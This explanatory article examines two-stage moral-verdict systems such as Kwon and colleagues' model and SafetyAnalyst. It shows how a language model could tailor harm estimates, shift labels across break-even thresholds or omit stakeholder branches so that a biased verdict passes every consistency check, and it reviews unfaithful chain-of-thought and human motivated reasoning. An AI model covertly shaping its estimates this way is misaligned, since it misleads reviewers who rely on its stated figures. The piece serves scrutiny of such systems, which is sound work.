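# Language models tailoring stated harm estimates to reach a preferred moral verdict

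## How a moral verdict is computed from a language model's estimates

Some software systems judge in two stages whether an act is morally acceptable. A language model reads a description of the act and states estimates, such as the cost of the damage or the chance that someone gets hurt. A fixed formula, called the combination rule, then turns the estimates into a verdict. Researchers build systems this way so that people can check how a verdict was reached. That check is unreliable if the model is already biased toward one verdict and states *tailored estimates*, which are estimates chosen to make the formula produce that verdict.

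A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. The model writes its answer in small pieces, each of which depends on all the text before it, including the model's own earlier output. Many models write out intermediate steps before the answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Writing these steps often improves the answer, but they may not show how the model reached it, even though they look like a record of that process.

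### Why designers separate the estimates from the rule

The simplest way to get a moral verdict from a language model is to ask for one, but a bare "unacceptable" gives a critic no reasoning to examine, and any explanation that comes with it may have played no part in producing it. Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *SAFETYANALYST* to models such as GPT-4, which can explain their decisions, but without a reliable causal link between the two.

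Psychologists had formulas for moral judgment that anyone could inspect, but the formulas could not read a story. In *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*, Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2024) proposed combining them with a language model. The model reads the story and estimates the numbers, and the formula computes a verdict from them. If the model estimates that a window repair will cost 600 dollars and a reviewer thinks that is too high, the reviewer can ask a glazier, replace the number and run the formula again.

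In an earlier design, described in *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) had a model answer a series of sub-questions about a case, such as what purpose the broken rule serves and who gains or loses. The same prompt then asked whether, taking all this into account, breaking the rule was OK. Readers can see the sub-answers, but the final answer does not have to follow from them. The sub-questions also did not reliably improve accuracy. In a comparison reported by Kwon and colleagues, accuracy rose from 64 to 66 percent for InstructGPT, an older model, but fell from 84 to 72 percent for GPT-4.

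Some evidence also suggests that models left to do their own weighing use a rule that nobody chose. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked ten leading models which of two people is morally better, describing each person by a single act in one round and by two acts in another. The sum of the single-act ratings accounted for 73 percent of the variation in how the models rated people with two acts. Yet all ten models ranked a person with one extreme good deed and one minor wrong above a person with two minor good deeds, although the sums were nearly equal. The experiment concerns people's characters and contains no harm estimates, so it supports a fixed outside formula only by analogy. It does suggest that a designer who wants plain addition cannot rely on the model to do it.

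*Morality is Contextual* (2025) presents COMETH, a pipeline in which a language model extracts features of the context and a separate step then produces the judgment. Models that gave verdicts directly generally matched human judgments at a rate of 0.44 to 0.46, and a small Llama model often failed to answer in the required format.

### Property damage and the price of repair

Kwon and colleagues built an early design of this kind on the March 2023 version of GPT-4. They took 148 short scenarios from Jin and colleagues' collection, each about someone who might be breaking a rule by jumping a queue, damaging a neighbour's property, or cannonballing into a pool at a summer camp that forbids it. The collection records the share of people who found each act acceptable. Kwon's team tried three ways of dividing the work.

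Method 1 relies most on GPT-4. The researchers show it all the scenarios of one type and ask what information matters for judging whether each act is acceptable. GPT-4 lists features, such as whether anyone is threatening the main character's son, and chooses whether the answer for each should be yes or no, a number from −50 to 50, or an open number. The researchers then open a separate chat for each scenario and ask for a value for every feature. A linear regression finds the weighted sum of these values that best predicts the human judgments.

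In Method 2, the features come from published psychology research, and GPT-4 answers questions that human participants had already answered. One question is whether the children in the art tent next to the pool will get distracted, with four possible replies from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". Software codes the replies as 1 to 4, and a regression again combines them.

Method 3 keeps those questions but replaces the regression with a formula from the psychological literature where one exists. No formula existed for the pool, so the method kept the regression there. Of the three methods, it is the clearest case of a combination rule that is separate from the model.

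The formula for property damage comes from an odd little story. A rich stranger offers a man called Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property while the neighbour cannot be asked. The offer ranges from 100 dollars to a million, and in one version the stranger threatens to kill Hank's son instead. The damage ranges from painting the mailbox blue to demolishing the house. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *The Cognitive Mechanisms of Contractualist Moral Decision-Making*, argued that people settle such cases by imagining a bargain. If the offer is large enough for Hank to make it up to the neighbour, the neighbour would probably agree, and the act becomes acceptable. Their rule is:

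p = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ · (offer − β · comp)))

- *p* is the probability that people judge the act acceptable, between 0 and 1.
- *offer* is what the stranger will pay Hank.
- *comp* is the price of the damage. Kwon and colleagues define it as the cost of reversing the damage. In the original study it was the sum a person would demand to put up with the damage voluntarily, which can be a good deal more.
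- *β* scales that price up to cover the trouble, the hurt feelings and the strain between neighbours.
- *γ* sets how sharply the verdict responds. With a small γ, p drifts slowly upward as the offer grows, and with a large one it jumps from near 0 to near 1.
- *exp* is the exponential function, which keeps p between 0 and 1 however large the sums get.

When the offer equals β · comp, the bracket is zero and p is one half. A larger offer raises p above one half, and a higher price of damage lowers it below one half. The original study converted dollars into utilities before applying the rule, so that each extra dollar counted for less than the one before.

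The formula describes people on average. In a longer account of the Hank experiments, Levine (2024) reports that about 60 percent of participants rejected every case they saw, regardless of the sums. In the cases with money, the story includes the offer, so the model only has to copy it. The model has to estimate only the price of the damage, so it can influence the verdict only through that estimate.

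Method 3 only equalled GPT-4 answering alone on yes-or-no accuracy, at 84 percent, but it was much better at predicting how many people would approve. The average error fell from 0.29 to 0.11. Part of that improvement probably comes from the rules, since psychologists had developed them using human answers to the same kinds of case. A second experiment, about overfishing, favoured the split more clearly, with the combined system getting every case right and GPT-4 alone getting half right.

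The separate chats prevent one scenario from affecting the estimates for another. But each chat still contains the whole story, including the stranger, the money and the broken windows, which reveals the moral question and is enough for a model to lean towards a verdict before it has estimated anything.

### Harm-benefit trees

SafetyAnalyst, the system of Li and colleagues, asks for far more estimates and puts them to practical use. Its task is to decide whether an AI system could safely answer a given request. It assumes that the AI complies with the request and works out what might follow, in a fixed order:

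1. List the stakeholders, meaning every person, group or institution that the answer might affect.
2. For each stakeholder, list the actions that might harm them, using a standard catalogue of AI risks.
3. For each action, list the harmful effects, from a set of 15 that runs from death to ecosystem damage.
4. Give each effect three labels. Likelihood is low (under 30 percent), medium (30 to 70 percent) or high (over 70 percent). Extent is minor, significant, substantial or major. Immediacy records whether the effect comes at once or later.
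5. Do the same for benefits.

The result branches from stakeholders to actions to effects, hence the name "harm-benefit tree". Large commercial and open models produced 18.5 million such features for about 19,000 requests, and the researchers used these to train two small models, one that writes the harms and one that writes the benefits. A separate formula then computes a harmfulness score, H:

H = Σ γ · W(action) · W(likelihood) · W(extent) · W(immediacy)

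The sum runs over every effect of every action on every stakeholder. Each W is a weight for one label, so that a high likelihood counts for more than a low one. γ stands for discounts on later effects and on benefits, and is unrelated to the γ in Hank's formula. Benefits are subtracted. The rule has 28 adjustable numbers, which the developers fitted to 500 requests already marked harmful or harmless. A request counts as unsafe if H is above zero.

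One published example is the request "Can you explain how phishing scams work?" In one branch of its tree, the stakeholder is individuals at risk of phishing attacks, the action is fraud (a form of deception), and the effect is "social deficits", a category that covers rejection and loss of reputation or trust. The effect's likelihood is high, its extent is significant, and it is immediate. The product of the weights for these labels adds 0.21 to the score. Businesses might also use the explanation to improve their security training and so gain accurate information, and this benefit subtracts 0.13. All the branches together sum to −0.05, which is just below zero and so counts as safe.

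A reader who finds "high" too strong for that first effect can dispute the label and see exactly what changing it would do. Li and colleagues tested this kind of scrutiny by paying 126 people to check samples of the trees. For harms written by the two small models, the checkers accepted 73 percent of the likelihood labels and 70 percent of the extent labels, but found only 54 percent of the effects plausible. Li and colleagues describe the overall result as broad agreement, but the checkers disputed more than a quarter of the likelihood and extent labels, so two honest estimators could easily choose different ones.

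As a classifier, SafetyAnalyst performed about as well as GPT-4 answering directly. It scored 81.2 against GPT-4's 81.6 on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed dangers and false alarms. Its developers call interpretability its most critical advantage, which seems right given these scores. The formula computes its predictions solely from the labels in the tree, which makes them easier to interpret but also means that any errors or bias in the labels will carry through to the predictions.

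### When the estimates are tailored

In Hank's case, suppose the stranger offers 1,000 dollars to have the neighbour's windows broken. For simplicity, let β be 2 and use the dollar amounts without conversion. If the model estimates the repair at 400 dollars, the bracket in the formula is 1,000 − 800 = 200, and the verdict is "acceptable". If it estimates 600 dollars, the bracket is 1,000 − 1,200 = −200, and the verdict is "unacceptable". Now suppose a model would estimate 400 dollars if it were only pricing windows, but gives 600 because it already leans towards condemning the act. A reviewer would find a plausible price and correct arithmetic, and would have no reason to suspect that the verdict had shaped the price.

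A tailored estimate is one that differs from what the model would have stated had it not favoured a particular verdict. "Favoured" means that something in the model or its prompt pushes the output towards one verdict before the estimates exist, and it implies nothing about feelings or intentions. The definition compares the stated number with the one the model would otherwise have given, not with the true value. The 600 dollar figure for windows would still be tailored if windows really cost that much.

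Li and colleagues report that SafetyAnalyst mishandled a request for a post persuading parents to feed honey to infants under 12 months, because its harm-benefit tree left out the physical harm to the babies. An ordinary error, such as a gap in what the small models had learned, would be enough to explain the omission. To call it tailoring, one would have to show that the harm appears in the tree when nothing favours a verdict of "safe".

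Tailoring also differs from random noise. Language models usually pick each word partly by chance, so the same question may produce an estimate of 380 dollars on one run and 430 on the next. This noise moves estimates in both directions, and averaging many runs reduces it, but averaging doesn't remove a consistent shift towards one verdict. Kwon and colleagues set GPT-4's temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero. This makes the estimates more consistent but no more independent of the verdict.

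Tailoring, as defined here, does not have to involve lying, though some tailored estimates could be lies. A liar has one figure in mind and states another to mislead. A model may produce a tailored 600 with no trace of a 400 in its processing, because its lean towards condemnation shaped the only figure it reached.

### Faithful reasoning and motivated reasoning

The model often writes a chain of thought before its estimates, and reading it might reveal tailoring. Whether it does depends on two properties that are easy to confuse.

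In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) call reasoning faithful if the stated reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer. Reasoning is commonly unfaithful because of post-hoc rationalization, in which the model settles on an answer first and then gives reasons to support it. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) treats this as one of two main sources of unfaithfulness, the other being reasoning whose steps do not really connect with the question or the answer. The usual sign of post-hoc reasoning is that a model gives the same answer with and without its chain of thought, but this is a rough guide. In the experiments of *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), answers mostly stayed the same when the model started with a strong belief, but unfaithfulness was more likely when its belief was weak.

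Motivated reasoning is a fault in the reasoning process itself. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, take the term from psychology, where it means reasoning towards a desired outcome, for instance by emphasising the reasons for it and downplaying the reasons against it. They stress that this can happen whether or not the model's stated reasoning is faithful. A model might, in their terms, sincerely believe its own distorted reasoning, and its transcript would then accurately record a biased process.

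Three invented transcripts about Hank's windows show how motivated reasoning differs from an unfaithful transcript. In the first, the model writes that smashing a neighbour's windows is a serious wrong, that the damage must therefore be serious, and that 600 dollars seems right. If that is how it reached the figure, the transcript is faithful and the reasoning is motivated. In the second, the model writes that ten panes at 60 dollars each make 600, but it had already chosen the total because it leaned towards condemnation, and it added the panes afterwards. The reasoning is motivated and the transcript is unfaithful. In the third, the model recalls a typical repair bill of 400 dollars and then makes up a calculation to match. The transcript is unfaithful, but the estimate is not tailored.

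A reader who established that a chain of thought was faithful would still have to ask whether the process it records was fair. The bias is visible only in the first transcript, and even there a reader could mistake it for moral seriousness.

Cox and colleagues also distinguish two ways a model that is pushed towards a wrong answer can reach it. In *confabulation*, the model states false premises from which the answer does follow. In *non-entailment*, it states true premises and then gives an answer that does not follow from them. When software applies the combination rule, the verdict always follows from the estimates, which rules out non-entailment. A model that leans towards a verdict can then reach it only through the numbers and labels it states. These need not be clearly false, since repair prices vary and a "medium" likelihood in SafetyAnalyst covers everything from 30 to 70 percent.

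## How changing the estimates changes the verdict

A combination rule turns estimates into a verdict, but anyone can also work backwards from a chosen verdict to find estimates that would produce it. This calculation shows how far an estimate has to shift before the verdict changes, and sometimes a very small shift is enough.

### The break-even value

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that in Hank's case γ is 0.01 per dollar, β is 2, and the stranger offers 1,000 dollars to have the neighbour's windows broken. Suppose also that a model that has no preferred verdict would estimate the damage at 700 dollars. Multiplying that estimate by β gives 1,400 dollars, and subtracting this from the offer leaves −400 dollars. Multiplying −400 by γ gives −4, which the formula converts to a p of about 0.02, so hardly anyone would find the act acceptable on this estimate.

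At a price of 500 dollars, β · comp equals the offer. This price is the *break-even value*, the value of an estimate at which the rule's verdict changes.

| Estimated damage | Offer − β · comp | p | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| $700 | −$400 | 0.02 | unacceptable |
| $550 | −$100 | 0.27 | unacceptable |
| $500 | $0 | 0.50 | break-even |
| $450 | $100 | 0.73 | acceptable |
| $300 | $400 | 0.98 | acceptable |

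A model that favours "acceptable" has to lower its stated price from 700 dollars to a little under 500, a cut of about 29 percent. At 450 dollars, the formula predicts that 73 percent of people will approve.

Near 500 dollars, a ten-dollar change in price moves p by about five percentage points, but near 700 it moves p by less than half a point. Changing γ doesn't change the break-even value, but with γ at 0.001, lowering the price from 700 to 450 dollars would raise p only from 0.40 to 0.52. The change would look modest if the system reported p, but a system that reports only yes or no would still reverse its verdict.

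For a yes-or-no verdict, the size of an error matters less than whether it moves the estimate across the break-even value. Pricing the windows at 1,400 dollars instead of 700 leaves the verdict unchanged, but pricing them at 490 instead of 510 reverses it. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) describes the same effect in a system where a language model predicts the probability of a hazard and software carries out an action only if that probability is at or below a fixed threshold. The average error in the probabilities does not determine how bad the resulting decisions are. A model could therefore have a good accuracy record and still tailor its estimates in the few cases where a small shift changes the verdict.

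### Spreading a shift over several numbers

Many harm estimates are products of other estimates, so a model can change the total substantially with a small change to each factor. Suppose an act exposes 20 people to a 50 percent chance of an injury costing 1,000 dollars. The expected harm is 20 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 10,000 dollars. To halve it, a model could halve one factor, which a reviewer might notice, or cut all three by about 21 percent. With 16 people, a 40 percent chance and 780 dollars per injury, the expected harm is 4,992 dollars.

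The more factors a model multiplies to get an estimate, the less it has to cut each one to lower the result by a given proportion. To multiply a product of *n* factors by *r* while changing every factor by the same proportion, a model multiplies each by the *n*th root of *r*. Halving a product of five factors takes a cut of 13 percent in each, and halving a product of ten takes a cut of under 7 percent in each.

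A model's estimate of the price of Hank's windows could shift in this way during its chain of thought. Suppose an unbiased model would count ten panes, allow an hour for each and charge 70 dollars an hour including glass, for a total of 700 dollars. A biased model might instead count nine panes at 54 minutes each and 61 dollars an hour, for a total of about 494 dollars, which is low enough to make the act acceptable. A reviewer who checked the pane count, the time and the rate one by one could reasonably approve all three. Comparing the total with a glazier's quote for the whole job would be a better check, because the cuts are small individually but have a large combined effect.

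### Weak points in SafetyAnalyst's weights

SafetyAnalyst also multiplies its inputs, but they are labels, so an estimate can move only in steps. How much one step changes the score depends on the weights that Li and colleagues fitted to their marked examples. These weights are very uneven, and an effect of low likelihood or a harm of minor extent adds almost nothing. If a model changes one label on a serious harm from "medium" to "low" likelihood, or from "significant" to "minor" extent, the harm stays visible in the tree but barely affects the score.

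Changing one label would have reversed the verdict on the phishing request, which scored −0.05 and so counted as safe. One branch of its tree describes a financial loss to businesses through fraud, with medium likelihood, significant extent and immediate effect. It adds 0.07 to the score. The branch about social harm to individuals has the same action, extent and immediacy but a high likelihood, and it adds 0.21. The formula has no weights for the stakeholder or the kind of effect, so the likelihood label accounts for the whole difference. If the model had labelled the businesses' loss as highly likely, that branch would also have added 0.21, raising the total to 0.09 and making the request count as unsafe. The boundary between medium and high is 70 percent, so raising the likelihood estimate from 69 to 71 percent would have been enough to change the verdict.

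Benefits affect the verdict less than harms do. In the fitted rule, a benefit has 7.59 percent of the weight of an otherwise equal harm, so offsetting one harm takes about thirteen benefits. An earlier version of the paper put the figure at 13.4 percent, and the phishing example, in which the largest benefits subtract 0.13 each, seems to use that older weight. With either figure, a model that favours "safe" gets much closer to that verdict by lowering its estimate of one harm than by adding one benefit.

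Li and colleagues also tested which labels matter most by randomly shuffling one type of label across all requests and measuring how well the system still separated harmful requests from harmless ones. On WildJailbreak, the set of artificial requests that supplied the examples for fitting, shuffling the likelihood labels lowered F1 from 88.8 to 76.6, while shuffling the extent labels left it at 89.1. Likelihood labels therefore matter most, at least for overall classification. However, random shuffling pushes scores in both directions, so the test may understate how much a consistent shift in one direction could affect a borderline request.

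A model can also change the score by omitting branches, because the score is a sum over them. For harmful requests, the two small models list 15 stakeholders on average, with 3.9 harmful actions per stakeholder and 3.6 effects per action. Omitting one stakeholder therefore removes about 14 harmful effects. It also removes that stakeholder's benefits, but these have little weight in the score.

An omission is harder to notice than a doubtful label. Li and colleagues paid people to check the trees and asked them about the features listed, such as whether a stated likelihood was reasonable, but not about what was missing. A tree like the one for the honey request, which left out the physical harm to infants, could rate well on every question and still lead to the wrong verdict.

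### A check that always passes

When a language model makes the decision itself, a reviewer can compare the decision with the model's stated estimates, and the two are often inconsistent. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares models' stated probabilities with their choices and infers the probability at which each model switches actions. The instructions presented the same payoffs as a target probability, as penalties for the two kinds of error, or as a bet. The switching point changed with the presentation, and models often required a higher probability before acting when the choice looked like a bet.

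Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tested whether models can describe the rule behind their own decisions. They used four diagnostic tasks, such as deciding whether a patient has diabetes, and tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort along with two open models. Each model stated a probability of illness in one chat and gave a diagnosis or deferred in another. The models also reported how heavily they weighed a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. These reported weights, combined with the stated probabilities, matched only 24 to 58 percent of the decisions. Weights that the researchers inferred from the decisions matched 61 to 82 percent.

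*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) applies a similar check to emergency triage. It estimates the single break-even probability that best explains which patients a model refers to emergency care, given the model's own stated probabilities, then measures how often the decisions agree with that threshold. Low agreement would suggest that something besides the stated probability affects the decisions.

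A system that combines the estimates with a fixed rule would pass all of these checks even if the model had chosen every estimate to suit a verdict. Software computes the verdict, so it always follows from the estimates, and the inferred threshold is the one the designers chose. The fixed rule moves the bias into the estimates and removes the mismatch between estimates and verdict that a reviewer might have noticed.

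Supporters of these systems could reply that a bias in the estimates is easier to deal with than a bias in the verdict, since people can look up a repair price but not a moral judgment. That is a good reply for Hank's windows but a weaker one for many other inputs. Kwon and colleagues note that many features in their scenarios have no value an outsider could verify, such as whether a child cannonballing into the pool will distract anyone. The exceptions they name are the cost of property damage and the consequences of overfishing. For the other features, a reviewer would be replacing the model's judgment with their own.

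### Why the numbers alone cannot reveal tailoring

If the arithmetic always works out, a reviewer would have to look for tailoring in the estimates themselves, which is hard because different combinations of beliefs and values can lead to the same choice. Suppose two officials refuse permission for a fireworks display. One thinks there is a 10 percent chance of an injury and considers an injury 20 times as bad as the display is good. The other thinks the chance is 50 percent and considers an injury 4 times as bad. For both, the expected harm is twice the benefit, and nobody could tell from the refusal which official had which view. Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that the data fit several explanations equally well.

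Yamin and colleagues faced this problem when they used models' diagnoses to infer what the models care about. They asked each model for a probability and used its answer as a proxy for its belief. Someone looking for tailored estimates cannot do the same, because they are trying to find out whether the model would have given the same number without a favoured verdict.

Their results also give a reason for caution about stated probabilities. In a side experiment, they added the costs of a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral to the question about probability. These costs have no bearing on whether a patient is ill, yet the models' answers differed from their original ones by 0.11 to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.09 to 0.11 when the original question was repeated. The extra difference was slight for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and large for Llama 4 Scout, one of the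 open models. The experiment measured the size of the differences but not their direction, so it shows that information about a decision's consequences can affect a probability estimate, but not that the models moved towards a favoured diagnosis.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. Their first theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, so behaviour alone reveals little about what a person wants. The proof is very short because one can always define a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed behaviour.

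Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. Someone who pursues a goal competently behaves identically to someone who has the opposite goal and gets everything backwards, and describing the second person takes hardly more words than describing the first. More observation does not help either, because the argument already assumes complete knowledge of how the person behaves.

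The theorem concerns human goals and applies to harm estimates only by analogy, though a close one. A model that states a repair price of 600 dollars might have given that figure regardless of its verdict. It might also have raised the figure from 400 because it leans towards condemning the act, or lowered it from 800 because it leans towards approving. A reviewer cannot tell these cases apart without a further assumption. For example, the reviewer could assume that the cost of repairing a window does not depend on how much a stranger pays to have it broken. An experiment could then vary the payment and check whether the estimate changes.

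### High estimates and harsh verdicts

An honest judge also states high harms when condemning an act, because serious harm is a good reason for condemnation, so this pattern alone is not a reason to suspect a model of tailoring its estimates. If a fixed rule computes the verdict from the estimates, the rule also guarantees much of the correlation. Asking the model for a direct verdict in a separate chat avoids that circularity, but the result is still ambiguous, because a model that estimates honestly and gives weight to harm should give harsher direct verdicts where its estimates are higher.

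Researchers who study political bias have the same difficulty, which they call observational equivalence. In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) showed people endorsements of US ballot propositions together with reasons for or against them. Participants were more persuaded by reasons that fitted their existing beliefs, and an endorsement from their own party affected their intended vote more than twice as much as a reason in favour did. Motivated reasoning could explain both results, but so could a sincere belief that one's party tends to support better policies. When the researchers ran a stricter test by varying the order of the information, they found no sign of partisan motivated reasoning.

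A result from Kwon and colleagues also has two possible explanations. People often overestimated the cost of repairing the damage in Hank's case, while GPT-4's estimates followed the true costs closely. Yet across all the rule-breaking scenarios, the psychological models predicted human verdicts with 88 percent accuracy from people's estimates and 84 percent from GPT-4's. People who disapproved of an act may have inflated the repair cost, or they may have been bad at estimating repair costs and judged the act by the cost they believed. Kwon and colleagues do not determine which explanation is correct.

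### When tailoring is easy and when it is hard

Vague scales make tailoring easy. SafetyAnalyst's definitions classify a harm as "minor" if dealing with it does not require "significant intervention or resources", and as "significant" if it does. An effect's weight in the score rises from almost nothing to its full value at that boundary, yet the definitions do not specify how much intervention is significant. A model could choose either label for a broken wrist or a week of lost wages and defend the choice. A reviewer who cannot check the label against a fact has little ground for objecting.

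Tailoring is also easier when an honest estimate would put the verdict close to the threshold. Phishing, for example, scores −0.05 in a collection where a quarter of requests score below −1.34 and another quarter score above 3.71. A second opinion would be most useful in these borderline cases, and a reviewer is least likely to be surprised by a lopsided result in them.

A quantity with a known value offers more protection against tailoring if someone checks the individual figure. The close match between GPT-4's estimates of repair costs and the true costs is encouraging, but a correlation across many acts is a weak safeguard, because it would stay the same if a model cut every price by 30 percent. The acts in Hank's story also differ so much in cost that changing the price of some windows by 200 dollars would barely affect the correlation.

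Distance from the threshold gives more protection. Under the invented parameters, a model would have to price the damage below 500 dollars to make demolishing the house acceptable for 1,000 dollars, and any reader would object. In SafetyAnalyst, a single effect can add at most 1 to the score, so lowering a request's score from 3.71 to zero by softening harms would mean relabelling at least four of the heaviest possible effects, or about eighteen if each added 0.21, as the largest one did in the phishing example. Even a verdict this far from the threshold is vulnerable to omission, because leaving out two well-chosen stakeholders could remove that many effects without putting a questionable label in the tree.

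## The same pattern in people, and whether models copy it

The arithmetic shows that a model could shade its estimates to suit a verdict, but not that any model does. Psychologists have measured something very similar in people. Someone who thinks an act is wrong in itself usually also believes that it works badly and does a lot of harm, and experiments suggest that the moral judgment partly causes the belief. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may have learned to do the same.

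### The footbridge and four public policies

In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill several people on the track, and the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Most people say pushing him is wrong. Philosophers like the case because it seems to force a choice between avoiding a terrible act and saving more lives.

According to *What Dilemma?* (Liu and Ditto, 2013), many people avoid that choice by changing their view of the facts. Compared with participants who found pushing the man acceptable, those who thought sacrificing him was inherently immoral rated him less likely to stop the trolley and expected him to suffer more pain. These are estimates of likelihood and severity, which SafetyAnalyst also asks its models to label, and both leaned towards the participant's verdict.

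How much such a shift matters depends on the break-even probability. If five people are on the track and the man is certain to die, pushing him saves more lives on average than it takes whenever the chance of stopping the trolley is above 20 percent. Someone who puts the chance at 15 percent no longer faces a dilemma, because counting lives also favours leaving the man alone.

Liu and Ditto found the same pattern in opinions about real policies. Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'* reports that they surveyed 1,567 visitors to a research website about capital punishment, forceful interrogation of terrorist suspects, embryonic stem cell research, and teaching teenagers about condoms. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how morally wrong each practice was, and whether it would be wrong even if it achieved its aims, then answered questions about its likely drawbacks and benefits.

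On all four issues, the more strongly people believed a practice was wrong regardless of its results, the fewer benefits and more harms they expected from it. People who thought condom education was wrong even if it prevented pregnancy and disease also tended to doubt that condoms prevent either. The link was somewhat stronger among conservatives, but the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, a commentary on the paper, notes that the difference was modest and that liberals showed the pattern too.

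### When a moral argument changes a factual belief

These surveys cannot show whether the moral judgment or the factual belief came first, since anyone who believes that the death penalty deters nobody and sometimes kills innocent people has good reason to oppose it. Respondents were asked to set consequences aside when answering the policy questions, but they may not be able to do so.

Liu and Ditto therefore ran an experiment, which Liu, Wojcik and Ditto describe in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*. They asked participants about their moral and factual beliefs on capital punishment, gave each of them one of two essays to read, and asked again. One essay argued that execution is inherently moral and the other that it is inherently immoral. Neither mentioned deterrence, wrongful convictions or any other harm or benefit.

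The essays changed people's factual beliefs as well as their moral views. Readers of the essay against execution came to think it less likely to prevent crime and more likely to kill innocent people, while readers of the other essay moved the opposite way. This study is the most relevant of the three to tailored estimates because the researchers changed the moral view and the estimates followed. There is some doubt about the mechanism, because an essay against execution might remind readers of wrongful convictions they had heard about, even if it never mentions them. Selective memory would then have changed the estimates without any drive for consistency, though readers would still have learned nothing new about the effects of executions.

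### Moral coherence and intuition

Liu and colleagues call their explanation *moral coherence*. People find it uncomfortable to believe that a wrong act would do good, so they try to remove the conflict. They adjust their belief about how well the act works, because that belief is often vague and easier to change than a gut feeling that the act is wrong. When Nebraska's legislators banned the death penalty in 2015, opponents of the penalty argued that it was immoral and failed to deter crime, while the governor defended it as moral and good for public safety. Hardly anyone in such debates says that their own side is right but that its policy will make things worse.

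Moral coherence theory allows influence in both directions, so learning that a policy harms people can also make it seem less moral. The theory goes further than the better-known account that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt published in 2001. Haidt argued that moral judgments usually begin as quick intuitions and that people find reasons afterwards, largely to justify themselves to others, so their stated reasons can be a poor guide to how they reached a verdict. Moral coherence adds that the search for support can change what people believe about the world, including the quantities that a combination rule would use.

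People can also protect a verdict by changing the principle they apply. *What is right is right* (Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants decided whether to sacrifice one man to save a hundred members of an orchestra. Liberals were less willing to sacrifice a Black man for the New York Philharmonic than a White man for the Harlem Jazz Orchestra, and they appealed to the rule against killing mainly when it supported their choice. A fixed combination rule prevents this switching but doesn't stop people from adjusting the facts.

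Careful reasoning about costs and benefits doesn't necessarily help either. The Cultural Cognition Project argues in a commentary that such reasoning is especially easy to steer toward a preferred conclusion because it depends on disputed evidence, and that people who are good at it may be better at steering it. This could be a problem for systems whose designers chose a cost-benefit formula to make moral judgment more objective.

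### Asking about values first

Barron, Becker and Huck (2025), in *Motivated political reasoning*, tested whether merely thinking about values can change factual beliefs. Their 2021 working paper explains why it should not. Whether someone wants a world of vegetarians has no bearing on how likely it is that injured animals feel pain. Factual beliefs can reasonably influence values, though, since believing that animals feel pain is a good reason to stop eating them.

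The experiment covered six contested topics, including migration, abortion and animal welfare, and gave participants no new information about them. One group of 375 Americans read six factual statements, such as "Animals feel less pain than humans," and rated how likely each was to be true. Another group of 385 first said how far they agreed with six moral statements, such as "It is wrong to eat animals," and then rated the same factual statements.

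Overall, the two groups' beliefs hardly differed, because the left and right had shifted in opposite directions and the shifts largely cancelled out. On a five-point scale, the gap between left and right was 0.27 points among participants who had not answered the moral questions and 0.47 among those who had. The left had moved slightly towards beliefs that support left-wing values, and the right had moved slightly away from them.

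This is moderate evidence that values influence beliefs. A fifth of a point is a small change, but asking people about views they already hold is a weak intervention. The researchers had published an analysis plan in advance, but it did not specify the regression that produced the main result. They also suspect that people were conforming to their political camp, which is a different explanation from privately wanting their views to be coherent.

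Money had no such effect. Some participants knew when they stated their beliefs that they would next divide three dollars between themselves and a charity, but they did not shift their beliefs to excuse keeping more of it. A chance to gain from a conclusion evidently does not always distort people's estimates, at least when the gain is this small.

### Sensible inferences from moral cues

A more charitable reading is that moral facts can be evidence about consequences. A parent who leaves a child alone for a selfish reason may be careless, and a careless parent's child may really be in more danger, so people who raise their estimate of the risk may be drawing a reasonable conclusion. Some of the link between beliefs and verdicts certainly exists because beliefs inform the verdict. Shou, Olney and colleagues found that people's choices in moral dilemmas varied with how likely they thought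 the outcomes were, and that the way the probabilities were stated also affected the choices.

*No Child Left Alone* (Thomas, Stanford and Sarnecka, 2016) found across six studies that people thought a child left alone was in more danger when the parent's reason for leaving was less acceptable. They judged the danger to be lower when the parent had left the child by accident. Newsday's *Where are their parents?* argues that leaving a child by accident is in fact riskier, because a parent who leaves on purpose can first make sure that the child has a phone and knows the safety rules. This argument is persuasive for accidents but applies less to comparisons between deliberate reasons, where people might still be inferring carelessness.

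UC Irvine's *Why are we so afraid to leave children alone?* (2016) reports that moral disapproval inflated participants' risk estimates even more when they could also say whether the mother had done wrong. The researchers had expected the extra question to reduce participants' need to express disapproval through the risk estimate. This result is harder to explain as sensible inference, because the facts of the story were the same with or without the question.

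In *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*, Ames and Fiske (2013) kept the harm constant, which removed most of the room for inference. In one of their stories, which The Huffington Post describes, a chief executive makes a bad investment that cuts employees' pay. Participants who read that the executive did it on purpose rated the pay cut as worse than did those who read that it was a mistake, although the loss was identical. Across the studies, the effect also appeared in estimates of harm in money, and it persisted when participants had an incentive to be accurate. These results make it harder to explain the effect by saying that a deliberate loss really is worse because it adds a betrayal.

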